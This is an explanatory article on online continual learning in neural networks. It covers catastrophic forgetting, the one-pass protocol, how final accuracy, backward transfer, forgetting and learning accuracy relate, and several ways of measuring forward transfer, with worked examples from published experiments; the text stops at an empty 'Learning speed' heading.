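# Forgetting, Learning Accuracy and Forward Transfer in Online Continual Learning

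## Learning a stream of tasks in one pass

In continual learning, a single model learns from data whose distribution changes over time and must retain what it learned earlier. Online continual learning adds the constraint that data arrive in small batches and each example appears only once in the stream. In most experiments, the model is a neural network that classifies images, and the stream is a sequence of tasks, each a block of data that usually introduces new classes. At the end, researchers test the network on every task. They also measure its accuracy on each task just after learning it, and how much of that accuracy it lost during later training.

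MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a convenient running example. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9), and a network learns the pairs in that order. Each pair is a task with about 12,000 training images. Split MNIST is a toy problem, but most of the difficulties of online continual learning appear in it.

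Keeping all the data and retraining the model from scratch whenever more arrives would avoid the problem. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to do this, despite the computation it requires. Continual learning aims to update the model with little more computation than training on the new data alone.

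### Catastrophic forgetting

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that would lower it. The loss measures errors only on the current batch. So once 2s and 3s have replaced 0s and 1s in the stream, training adjusts the weights only to lower the loss on 2s and 3s, and they drift away from the values that separated 0 from 1.

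Researchers expected some damage from this but didn't know how much. Van de Ven and colleagues recall that Hinton and co-workers guessed in 1986 that the effects of many small weight changes on old material would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that they don't, using a network that learned addition. They first trained it on the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right, and then on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting catastrophic because people who learn a second list of word pairs lose the first list only gradually.

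The same network can learn both sets of examples if they alternate during training, so the forgetting in such experiments comes from the order of the data, not from the network being too small. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of weights that all the material has to share. But this sharing also lets a network generalise to examples it has never seen.

A score of zero on an old task can also overstate how much a network has forgotten. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, found that a network could often relearn very quickly what it seemed to have lost completely. Later work found cases of more severe forgetting.

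### Stability and plasticity

Any kind of memory must be sensitive to new input without letting it wreck what is already there. This problem is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, and French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of it. In *Adaptive resonance theory*, Grossberg (2013) dates the name to his work of 1980, nine years before the addition experiment. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, Grossberg (1984) asks how a system can have "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". His example was reaching for an object. The link between eye and hand seems fixed in adults, but it adapts quickly when they put on prisms that invert the view.

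Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, extended the dilemma to artificial networks that sort patterns into categories. They wrote that such a network must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events but remain stable when events are irrelevant or repeated. Their design had one subsystem for familiar patterns and another that responded to unfamiliar ones by starting a search for a new category.

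The meaning of "stability" has shifted a little since these early statements, where it was largely protection against input that isn't worth learning. In continual learning every task is worth learning, and stability means keeping the accuracy on 0 and 1 while the network trains on 2 and 3. Plasticity is the ability to learn 2 and 3 at all. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) call a shortage of plasticity "intransigence". They expect a method that keeps its weights close to those learned on old tasks to forget less and be more intransigent. They add that a strong trade-off, though usual, suggests either that the network has run out of capacity or that the method uses its capacity poorly. On that reading, the trade-off is common but not inevitable, and experiments are needed to determine how strict it is in a given case.

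### The one-pass protocol

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) observed that most earlier work used a few tasks with plenty of data each and let the network go over each task's data several times. They instead set out a one-pass protocol with many tasks and few examples per task. The network receives one example or a small batch, updates its weights, and does not receive those examples again. Examples come in random order within a task, and their distribution changes abruptly when the next task begins. Their streams had 20 tasks. In the digit streams, each task had 1,000 examples in batches of 10, so the network made 100 updates per task.

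In offline continual learning, the learner also has no access to the data of earlier tasks, but it can shuffle and reuse the whole training set of the current one. This can allow much more training. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) trained a network offline on the digit pairs with 2,000 updates per pair and 128 images per update, or about 21 passes over the data. One online pass in batches of ten images gives about 1,200 updates per pair.

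Researchers define "online" differently. van de Ven and colleagues use it for learning in a single pass, and reserve "streaming" for data that arrive one example at a time. Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, also require the model to be usable after every update, which excludes any method that needs a long retraining session before it can answer. Such delays can lower *online accuracy*, which is accuracy on each incoming batch before the network trains on it. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), a system that rehearsed old examples during the stream reached 97.7%, while a variant that saved its rehearsal for a separate offline phase reached 87.6%.

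The single-pass protocol forbids going back to the stream, but a method can still train on some examples more than once. Most online methods have a replay memory, a small store of past examples that they may train on again. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues allowed 2,000 stored images for a stream of 50,000. A method may also make more than one update on a batch while it is available. In the same experiments, each incoming batch got three training steps for one dataset and nine for another, with a new sample drawn from the memory at each step.

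One pass would make learning hard even if networks never forgot anything. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato varied the number of passes on a stream of rotated digits, where each task turns the images by a different fixed angle:

| Training on rotated digits | 1 pass | 2 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all tasks shuffled together | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| A separate small network for each task | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
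| One network, tasks in sequence | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The figures are average accuracies over all 20 tasks at the end. The separate networks could not forget, because each network's weights stayed fixed once its task was over, yet they gained 11 percentage points between one pass and five. Their accuracy was low partly because each had only a twentieth of the usual number of hidden units, but size does not explain the gain. The shuffled network also improved. For the single network that took the tasks in sequence, extra passes lowered the final average. It learned each task more thoroughly but then forgot more of it, and the average drop on earlier tasks grew from 8 percentage points to 40.

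The effect of the single pass is even clearer on photographs, which are harder to classify than digits. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained a reference network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with the whole stream shuffled so that there were no task boundaries. It reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 28.2% for a network that received the classes in groups and replayed stored images. The order of the tasks therefore lowered accuracy by about seven points, but there was a far larger shortfall even when the stream was shuffled. They describe online methods in this common set-up as underfitting, meaning that the network has not yet learned its own training data well.

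### Two ways to test

The last layer of a classifier has one output unit per class, and the classifier predicts the class whose unit scores highest. Some networks have a separate output layer, called a head, for each task, which makes five heads of two units each for the digit pairs. Others use one output layer for all tasks, which here has ten units.

In task-incremental testing, the network receives each test image along with the task it belongs to. For a 9 from the fifth task, the network only has to choose between 8 and 9, so it can use the head for that pair and ignore the other heads. In class-incremental testing, the network doesn't receive the task and has to choose among all the classes so far, which after the fifth task are all ten digits. It then has to separate 9 from 4, although no batch of new data ever contained both. Chaudhry and colleagues consider class-incremental testing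 more practical and point out that knowing the task can make the test much easier. If a task had only one class, for example, naming the task would give away the answer.

Van de Ven and Tolias trained a network on the digit pairs in sequence with no protection against forgetting. It scored 87.19% in task-incremental testing but only 19.90% in class-incremental testing. Networks that trained on the data of all tasks so far scored 99.66% and 97.94%. Chance accuracy also differs between the settings, at 50% for two-way choices and 10% for ten-way ones. But a network that got the last pair right and called every other digit an 8 or a 9 would score almost exactly 19.90%. These were offline experiments with many passes over the data, so too little training can't explain the low class-incremental score.

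In task-incremental testing, the task is known, so keeping a separate network for each task would make forgetting impossible. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that the real challenge is to use what is learned on one task to help with another, rather than to prevent forgetting, and so to do better than separate networks with the same resources.

Domain-incremental testing lies between the two: the task stays hidden, but the network doesn't have to identify it. For the digit pairs, the network decides whether an image shows the first or the second member of its pair, which amounts to deciding whether the digit is even or odd.

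### Benchmarks and basic methods

Many benchmarks change the MNIST digits from task to task, by rotating them or by applying a fixed shuffle to their pixels (permuted MNIST). Others split an image dataset into groups of classes, as with the digit pairs; CIFAR-100 is often split into 20 tasks of five classes. Both kinds are still in use. *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025), for example, uses permuted and rotated MNIST and two image datasets split by class. In other streams, the data drift without sharp boundaries between tasks, either because an experimenter blends each task gradually into the next or because the world changed while someone was collecting the images.

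The simplest method is sequential training, also called fine-tuning, which trains the model on each batch as it arrives and does nothing about forgetting. It is usually the lower reference point in comparisons.

Experience replay mixes examples from the replay memory into each new batch, for instance ten old images with ten new ones. It is simple and hard to beat. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues compared it in 2023 with other methods, including several elaborations of replay, and a well-tuned plain version came within two and a half points of the best method on both benchmarks.

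Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no stored examples. It estimates how much each weight matters to the earlier tasks and adds a penalty to the loss for changing the important ones. The original version makes this estimate in an extra pass over each task's data, which a strict one-pass protocol rules out, so Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a version that keeps a running average instead.

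Lopez-Paz and Ranzato published gradient episodic memory (GEM) together with their protocol. Like replay, GEM stores examples, but it uses them to check each update. If a step would raise the loss on the stored examples of any earlier task, GEM substitutes the nearest step that would not. The check blocks only increases in loss, so training on 8 and 9 may still improve the network's performance on 0 and 1.

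## Final accuracy, forgetting and learning accuracy

The main scores in online continual learning all come from one table of test results and are related by simple arithmetic. This relationship explains how a method can forget much less than another and still finish with lower accuracy.

### The accuracy matrix

Each task has its own test set, which the network never trains on. Each time the network finishes a task, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test it on all T test sets, where T is the number of tasks. The results fill a table with T rows and T columns, the accuracy matrix. Its entry a(i,j) is the test accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented matrix for three tasks with two classes each, in percent:

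| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| After training on task 2 | 75 | 90 | 50 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

Each row gives the network's accuracy on every task at one moment, and each column tracks its accuracy on one task through the stream. The diagonal (90, 90, 90) gives the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, and the bottom row (60, 70, 90) gives the final accuracies. The entries above the diagonal are accuracies on tasks the network has not trained on yet, and some forward-transfer scores use them. Researchers can also test more often than once per task, even after every example, and each column then becomes a learning curve.

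### Four scores from one matrix

Final accuracy (ACC) is the average of the bottom row:

ACC = [a(T,1) + a(T,2) + … + a(T,T)] / T

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted in 2017 that most earlier work reported only this average. They added backward transfer (BWT), the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks from just after learning them to the end:

BWT = {[a(T,1) − a(1,1)] + … + [a(T,T−1) − a(T−1,T−1)]} / (T − 1)

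The sum leaves out the last task because no training follows it. A negative BWT means forgetting, while a positive one means later training improved the network's accuracy on earlier tasks.

Chaudhry and colleagues introduced the forgetting measure (FM) in 2018. It starts from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task before the end, which may have come some time after the network learned it:

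FM = average over tasks 1 to T − 1 of [highest of a(1,j), …, a(T−1,j)] − a(T,j)

The signs are opposite, so a network that forgets has a negative BWT and a positive FM.

Learning accuracy (LA) is the average of the diagonal:

LA = [a(1,1) + a(2,2) + … + a(T,T)] / T

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name learning accuracy (LA) and reported it beside ACC and the change in accuracy since each task was learned. Facebook's released code for GEM already had a line to print the same average as "Diagonal Accuracy", but it was disabled. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) used LA to measure plasticity. Chaudhry and colleagues' intransigence score also uses the diagonal, but compares it with the accuracy of a reference model.

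In the invented matrix, ACC is 73.3%, BWT is −25 percentage points, FM is 25 points and LA is 90%.

### How the scores fit together

ACC and LA average over the same T tasks. Their difference is therefore the average of a(T,j) − a(j,j) over all T tasks. For the last task this change is zero, because a(T,T) belongs to both averages. The changes on the other T − 1 tasks add up to (T − 1) × BWT, and dividing by T gives

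ACC = LA + ((T − 1)/T) × BWT

This is an identity: it holds for any method on any stream. In the invented matrix, 90 + (2/3) × (−25) = 73.3.

FM gives only a bound. The best past accuracy on a task can be higher than the accuracy just after learning, but it can't be lower, because a(j,j) is itself one of the past accuracies. FM is therefore at least as large as −BWT, and

ACC ≥ LA − ((T − 1)/T) × FM

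The two sides are equal when the network was at its best on every earlier task just after learning it.

If two methods have the same LA, the one with the higher BWT has the higher ACC. Each point of BWT adds half a point to ACC in a stream of two tasks and 0.95 of a point in a stream of twenty. Less forgetting can go with lower final accuracy only if LA falls too, for example because a penalty on changing the weights protects old tasks but slows the learning of new ones. The identity splits ACC into two parts but doesn't explain what changed either one, so only experiments can show whether a particular method has this effect.

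The identity also implies that, of two models with equal ACC, the one with larger BWT has lower LA. On average, it was less accurate on tasks when they were new and lost less accuracy afterwards. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend choosing the model with larger BWT and forward transfer when two models have similar ACC, but this is a poor choice if the system has to handle each task as soon as it arrives. The advice makes more sense if the stream will continue, since a network that has lost little accuracy so far may keep it for longer.

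### Two learners

Suppose a second learner, B, takes the same three tasks as the network in the matrix, A:

| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, just after learning | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90.0 (LA) |
| A, at the end | 60 | 70 | 90 | 73.3 (ACC) |
| B, just after learning | 80 | 65 | 60 | 68.3 (LA) |
| B, at the end | 78 | 64 | 60 | 67.3 (ACC) |

B barely forgets, with a BWT of −1.5 points compared with A's −25, but it still finishes six points behind because its LA is 21.7 points lower. With three tasks, only two-thirds of B's 23.5-point advantage in BWT, or 15.7 points, counts toward ACC. Even if B had forgotten nothing, it would have ended at 68.3%. To match A, it would have had to improve on its first two tasks by an average of 7.5 points after learning them.

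B's scores just after learning each task fall from one task to the next, as one might expect from a method that holds more and more of the network in place. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) warns that any method that restrains learning of the current task can show high backward transfer and low final accuracy. Partly for that reason, it moves BWT and forgetting to an appendix and treats average accuracy as sufficient for its main comparisons. ACC ranks A and B correctly if only the end result matters, but ACC alone can't show that A needs better protection and B needs to learn more.

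ACC also depends on the length of the stream. If A and B kept their LA and BWT over 20 tasks, B would have the higher ACC, at 66.9% against 66.25% for A. The last task, which cannot have been forgotten yet, makes up a third of ACC in the short stream but only a twentieth in the long one.

### Forgetting since when?

Chaudhry and colleagues justify measuring forgetting from the best past accuracy with an example of four tasks learned in sequence. Accuracy on the first task is 0.7 just after the network learns it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of the next three tasks. Forgetting is 0.3 when measured from the best accuracy, but 0.2 when measured from the accuracy just after learning, as in BWT. They object that the second figure doesn't depend on the accuracies in between, so it doesn't show that learning the second task improved accuracy on the first.

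Such late peaks are common with a replay memory. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* notes that replay can raise accuracy on an old task if it started low. But late peaks also occur without replay. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato published the full matrix for sequential training on rotated digits. Just after training on the first task, the network classified 27.8% of that task's test images correctly. Its accuracy on the first task rose to 47.6% after the fourth task, probably because the next few tasks rotated the digits by similar angles. By the end of training, it had fallen to 21.4%, which is 6 points below the first score and 26 below the best.

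Over that whole matrix, forgetting averages about 9 points when measured from the score just after learning, and about 19 when measured from the best score. This difference makes the bound loose. With an LA of 62.0%, it guarantees a final accuracy of only about 44%, but the network reached 53.1%.

BWT can show a gain on a task where FM shows forgetting. When a network was trained on permuted digits with GEM, its accuracy on the first task was 72.9% just after learning that task, 82.6% after the sixth task and 80.2% at the end. BWT compares the final accuracy with the first score, which gives a gain of 7 points, while FM compares it with the best score, which gives a loss of at least 2.

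BWT is the better score for explaining ACC because it appears directly in the identity. FM is better for checking whether the network has lost accuracy it once had. Even with LA fixed, a lower FM does not guarantee a higher ACC. Suppose accuracy on the first task in Chaudhry's stream had instead gone 0.7, 0.65, 0.5, 0.45. The network would have ended up less accurate on that task, yet FM for the task would have improved from 0.3 to 0.25, only because the peak was lower.

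### Names and variants

Researchers still measure forgetting from either starting point, often under the same name. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) measures it from the best past accuracy, as does Amazon's software library Renate. The documentation of another library, BeGin (*Metrics for CL*), defines "average forgetting" from the score just after learning, which makes it BWT with the sign reversed. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) defines both measures and calls the drop from just after learning "negative backward transfer".

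Other variants differ in how they handle improvement. Chaudhry and colleagues let forgetting be negative, which happens when a network ends with its best score yet on a task. *Can You Hear, Localize, and Segment Continually?* (2026) includes the final score when it takes the maximum, so its forgetting can never fall below zero, and a method that improves on an old task gets the same forgetting score as one whose performance stays the same. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware, defines forgetting as the size of the negative part of BWT and reports the positive part as a separate score.

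The other scores also go by several names. Riemer and colleagues call ACC "retained accuracy". *CL-VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for language models that take video as input, calls LA "mean finetune accuracy" and ACC "mean final accuracy". It describes LA as an upper bound on performance if there is no catastrophic forgetting. But by the identity, ACC exceeds LA whenever BWT is positive, so LA is an upper bound only if later training does not improve accuracy on earlier tasks on average. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) reports LA as a diagnostic alongside ACC and BWT. It also reports the gain on each task from just before to just after training on it, a(k,k) − a(k−1,k), to check that each round of training helped.

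A smaller difference is in the divisor. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula for BWT divides by T − 1, but Facebook's code for GEM averages over all T tasks, including the last, whose change is always zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report −16.5 points for EWC on permuted digits, which would be −17.4 by their formula. *Source code for utils.metrics* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) follows the formula. The discrepancy is slight with 20 tasks, but with two tasks the formula gives exactly twice the GEM code's figure.

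### More learning and more forgetting

Riemer and colleagues built on the GEM code, so their change in accuracy is also an average over all T tasks. ACC is therefore LA plus the change. They used Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's digit streams, but gave the network one new example at a time instead of a batch. The figures are averages over five runs, in percent for LA and ACC and in percentage points for the change. MER is their variant of experience replay, and GEM and MER could each store 5,120 examples.

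| | Rotated: LA | Change | ACC | Permuted: LA | Change | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 58.82 | −5.44 | 53.38 | 69.18 | −13.76 | 55.42 |
| EWC | 78.38 | −20.42 | 57.96 | 75.64 | −13.32 | 62.32 |
| GEM | 86.46 | +1.12 | 87.58 | 80.46 | +2.56 | 83.02 |
| MER | 87.62 | +1.94 | 89.56 | 86.36 | −0.86 | 85.50 |

On rotated digits, EWC forgot almost four times as much as sequential training. Its final accuracy was still 4.6 points higher, because its learning accuracy was 19.6 points higher. When Riemer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 new random seeds, EWC's lead in final accuracy shrank to 3.5 points.

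EWC's higher LA more likely comes from its larger updates than from its penalty, which can only restrain changes to the weights. Riemer and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.0003 for sequential training and 0.001 for EWC. They did not try EWC with any rate below 0.001. A network that takes steps a third of the size can be expected to learn much less in a single pass over 1,000 examples. The low forgetting of sequential training is also doubtful, because these figures, like BWT, are measured from the score just after learning. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's matrix for the same kind of stream, measuring from that score leaves out about half of the loss from the best score.

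On permuted digits, EWC and sequential training forgot nearly the same amount, and almost all of EWC's 6.9-point lead in ACC came from LA. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's earlier results on permuted digits were closer to the expected trade of lower LA for less forgetting. EWC's LA was 1.6 points lower than that of sequential training (78.4% against 80.0%), but it lost 3.3 points less afterwards and finished 1.7 points ahead. EWC therefore raised LA in one set of experiments and lowered it in the other, and the two sets used different batch sizes and learning rates. LA and forgetting scores depend on a method's settings as well as the method itself, so a comparison that changes both can't isolate the effect of the method.

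GEM and MER on permuted digits differ in the same way as A and B, but less sharply. GEM gained accuracy on old tasks and MER lost a little, but MER's final accuracy was 2.5 points higher because it had initially learned each task better.

Changing one method's settings can also change both its LA and its forgetting. Riemer and colleagues made a harder stream of 100 permuted-digit tasks with only 200 examples each. With 5,120 stored examples, MER had an LA of 59.44%, gained 3.08 points afterwards and ended at 62.52%. With 500 stored examples and retuned settings, its LA was higher, at 65.18%, but it then lost 17.78 points and ended at 47.40%. The version with more stored examples ended 15.12 points higher despite its lower LA, because the difference in what the two versions gained or lost afterwards (20.86 points) was larger than the difference in LA (5.74 points).

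### Networks that learn very little

A network that gives the same answer to every image never forgets anything. On tasks with two equally common classes, it scores 50% on every test, so its BWT and FM are both zero. Its LA is also 50%, which shows that it has learned nothing, since guessing would score the same.

Something close to this happened on Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Riemer and colleagues treated each alphabet as a task and gave it its own output layer:

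| Omniglot | LA (%) | Change (points) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 5.38 | −1.02 | 4.36 |
| EWC | 9.43 | −4.80 | 4.63 |
| GEM | 3.86 | +14.19 | 18.03 |
| MER | 69.12 | +6.11 | 75.23 |

Accuracy under sequential training fell by only one percentage point, but it had been only slightly above 5% to begin with. Riemer and colleagues tested whether the network had learned the examples in the first place by making up to 100 updates on each one as it arrived, but final accuracy never exceeded 5.5%. Some researchers report forgetting as a share of what the network had learned, which makes losses from different starting accuracies easier to compare.

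GEM is the stranger case, with the largest gain in the table but the lowest LA, and it finished 57 points behind MER. (The published gain and LA add up to 18.05, not 18.03.) A gain of 14 points from 4% doesn't indicate good memory, because the network did most of its successful learning of each alphabet after that alphabet's turn had passed. GEM can do this because, when it corrects an update, an adjustable constant pushes the update towards *lowering* the loss on stored examples. Riemer and colleagues had this turned on for Omniglot. LA measures accuracy on each task only when that task ends, so later learning appears as backward transfer.

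Forgetting can also lower LA without being counted in BWT. On Omniglot, the characters within each alphabet arrived one after another, so a network could forget the first characters before it was tested on that alphabet. Riemer and colleagues attribute part of GEM's low LA to this forgetting. GEM stores the most recent examples of a task, whereas MER gives every example seen so far the same chance of being stored in memory.

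## What forward transfer means

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on the learning of later ones. Researchers measure it in several ways, and one measure can show a positive effect where another shows a negative one.

Suppose a network has learned several tasks and reaches a new one with five classes, where guessing scores 20%. Its accuracy on the new task is 20% just before training on it and 70% just after. A fresh network of the same design reaches 65% if it trains on this task alone, and 80% if it trains on the data of all tasks so far, mixed together. A network's features are the values its last hidden layer computes for each image. With the original network frozen just before the new task, a small classifier fitted to its features using a few labelled examples scores 50%, compared with 35% for one fitted to the features of an untrained network.

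| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, minus that of an untrained network | 20 − 20 = 0 points |
| Learning accuracy (LA) | 70% |
| LA minus the accuracy of a network trained on this task alone | 70 − 65 = +5 points |
| LA minus the accuracy of a network trained on all tasks jointly | 70 − 80 = −10 points |
| Few-example classifier, minus the same on untrained features | 50 − 35 = +15 points |

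Forward transfer can be positive, negative or zero depending on the comparison used to measure it. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) divides what a network learns on a task into a contribution from the task's own data and a contribution from the past, and notes that no standard score measures the past's contribution directly. A single training run can't show how the same network would have done without its past, so every measurement needs a substitute for that result.

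### Accuracy before any training

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the network on each task just before its turn and subtract b(j), the accuracy of the network on task j before it had learned anything:

Zero-shot transfer = {[a(1,2) − b(2)] + … + [a(T−1,T) − b(T)]} / (T − 1)

"Zero-shot" means the network has had no examples of the task. On rotated digits, the score was 43 points for sequential training, 55 for EWC and 66 for GEM. Scores can be this high because all the tasks share ten classes and one output layer, and a network that recognises a 7 at one angle will often recognise it at a similar angle.

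On CIFAR-100, where each task had its own output layer, the same three methods all had forward transfer within a point of zero. Training on earlier tasks changes the shared layers, but the new task's output layer still has random weights. Even if the features separated the five new classes perfectly, this layer would assign labels to them at random. Accuracy was below 10% with some untrained output layers and above 35% with others, but the average stayed near the chance level of 20%.

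A separate input layer has a similar effect. Riemer and colleagues found that networks with a separate input layer for each rotation had a zero-shot transfer of 1.6 points, against 58.3 for EWC, although their LA was higher (81.0% against 78.4%). They reported zero-shot transfer only for rotated digits. They thought it made little sense for permuted digits, where the inputs are unrelated from task to task, or for Omniglot, where the outputs are unrelated.

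Zero-shot transfer can also be zero when earlier tasks clearly help with later ones. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments with a separate small network for each task, each new network started training as a copy of the previous one. On permuted digits, accuracy just after training rose from 18% on the first task to 57% on the last. The tasks should be about equally hard, so the inherited weights probably account for most of the rise. The reported forward transfer was exactly zero because the accuracies before training were measured on networks that had not yet received the copied weights.

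With a single output layer for all classes, the score can be negative even when the network has learned useful features. An untrained network with ten output units classifies about 10% of 2s and 3s correctly. After training on only 0s and 1s, it will predict 0 or 1 for almost every input and so get almost none of the 2s and 3s right.

Later papers changed the formula. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* allows b(j) to come from "an untrained or reference model", and these could give very different baselines. *FreeMOCA* averages all the entries above the diagonal of the accuracy matrix without subtracting a baseline. In the three-task matrix used earlier to define the scores, every entry above the diagonal is 50%, so *FreeMOCA*'s formula would give a forward transfer of 50%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula would give zero, since guessing also scores 50%.

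### Learning accuracy on its own

Some work treats LA itself as forward transfer. In *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) describe accuracy after training on the new task as the typical measure and cite Lopez-Paz and Ranzato among their examples. That citation is mistaken because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula uses accuracy before that training.

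LA reflects help from earlier tasks, but it also depends on many other things, including how difficult each task is. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's CIFAR-100 stream, sequential training reached 42% on the sixth task and 81% on the eleventh. The separate small networks also did much better on the eleventh task (61%, against 30% on the sixth), so most of the difference probably comes from the classes in each task.

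Learning accuracy also depends on the number of passes over each task. In sequential training on rotated digits, it was about 62% with one pass and 83% with five.

LA also depends on the learning rate, as the earlier comparison of EWC with sequential training suggested. Accuracy on the first task shows this most clearly, since there is no earlier task to help or hinder. EWC and GEM have nothing to protect at that point and train exactly as sequential training does. On rotated digits, their accuracies after the first task were nevertheless far apart:

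| Rotated digits, one pass | Learning rate | After first task (%) | LA (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 0.003 | 28 | 62 | 34 |
| EWC | 0.01 | 54 | 75 | 21 |
| GEM | 0.1 | 72 | 86 | 14 |

All three started from the same initial weights. On permuted digits, EWC and GEM also had the same learning rate, and both had an accuracy of 72.89% on the first task.

### Comparison with a network trained alone

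Subtracting the accuracy of a network trained only on task j, here s(j), removes most of the effect of task difficulty:

Transfer against single-task training = average over all tasks of a(j,j) − s(j)

This equals LA minus the average of s(j). If every method is compared with the same reference networks, the subtraction changes the sign and size of the scores, but the methods rank the same as under LA. The ranking can change only if each method has its own reference, trained with that method's learning rate, batch size and number of passes.

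In the table above, accuracy after the first task can serve as a rough substitute for s(j), because it comes from a network trained on one task with the method's own settings, and the rotations should be about equally hard. GEM has the highest LA but the smallest gain over its own reference, while sequential training has the lowest LA and the largest gain. This is partly because a network that already reaches 72% without training on earlier tasks has less room to improve.

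Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, adjust for this limited room. Their benchmark trains a simulated robot arm on a stream of tasks such as hammering and closing a window. For each task, A(j) is the average success rate over the whole period of training on it, and R(j) is the same average for a network that trains on that task alone. Transfer to the task is

F(j) = [A(j) − R(j)] / [1 − R(j)]

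and the overall score is the average over tasks. If the reference succeeds half the time on average and the continual learner 60% of the time, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 would mean success from the first step. The formula breaks down if the reference is perfect throughout, so they left out trivial tasks. They acknowledge that the result depends on the learning algorithm's settings, and that it measures faster learning, which need not mean better performance at the end.

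The same division almost removes the differences between methods on the rotated digits, using accuracy at the end of each task instead of the average over training. Each method gained between 46% and 49% of its room for improvement. GEM's transfer is therefore the highest by LA, the lowest by the plain difference and about the same as the others' by the normalised difference. One published run per method is not enough to determine which method transfers best.

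Wołczyk and colleagues also estimated how much transfer a good method should achieve. For every ordered pair of tasks, they trained a network on the first task and then the second, and measured transfer to the second. They then took the highest transfer from any earlier task for each task in their 20-task stream, and these values averaged 0.46. A method could do better by combining what it learned from several tasks.

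*Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) adapts the formula from reinforcement learning to a broader range of continual learning problems. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports two forward-transfer scores, one based on accuracy before training and the other on a comparison with single-task training.

### Why the reference must match in size

In their main results, Riemer and colleagues report figures for independent networks, one per task, which look like a single-task reference. These networks averaged 60.74% on rotated digits and 55.80% on permuted digits. Subtracting those figures from the LA of sequential training gives a transfer of −1.9 points on rotated digits and +13.4 on permuted digits. One would expect the opposite, because the rotated tasks resemble one another and the permuted tasks have unrelated inputs.

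The explanation is that the independent networks, like Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's, had only a twentieth of the usual number of hidden units. They could also start as copies of their predecessors, so they weren't free of transfer. This is a reasonable comparison of ways to allocate a fixed number of units, but it can't isolate the effect of earlier tasks.

The error can be large, as on Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's permuted digits. Their separate small networks averaged 45%, while sequential training with the full-size network had an LA of 80%, an apparent transfer of 35 points. But the full-size network already scored 78.4% after training on only the first task, so the gain over that baseline is 1.6 points.

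The reference score also varies randomly. When Riemer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 new seeds, the independent networks averaged 66.27% on rotated digits, 5.5 points higher than before. Any transfer score measured against them would have dropped by the same amount.

### Comparison with joint training

Chaudhry and colleagues use a stronger reference. For task k, they train a model on the data of tasks 1 to k together and call its accuracy on task k a*(k). Intransigence is the shortfall from that accuracy:

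I(k) = a*(k) − a(k,k)

The invented learner has an intransigence of 10 points. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret positive intransigence as negative forward transfer, and negative intransigence as positive forward transfer. But the joint model also learns from the earlier tasks, and keeps access to them throughout. The invented learner beat the network trained alone by 5 points, so it did gain from earlier tasks, but less than it would have from joint training. Intransigence therefore measures how far a method falls short of joint training, and it can be positive even when earlier tasks help.

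The gap is especially hard to close in class-incremental testing, where the joint model can compare images of old and new classes directly. Joint training also takes a lot of compute because it needs a new model for every task, and Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximation when it takes too much. *NIRANTAR* (2025), a speech recognition benchmark, reports forward transfer against a model fine-tuned on the new data and intransigence against one trained jointly on all data so far.

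### Learning speed

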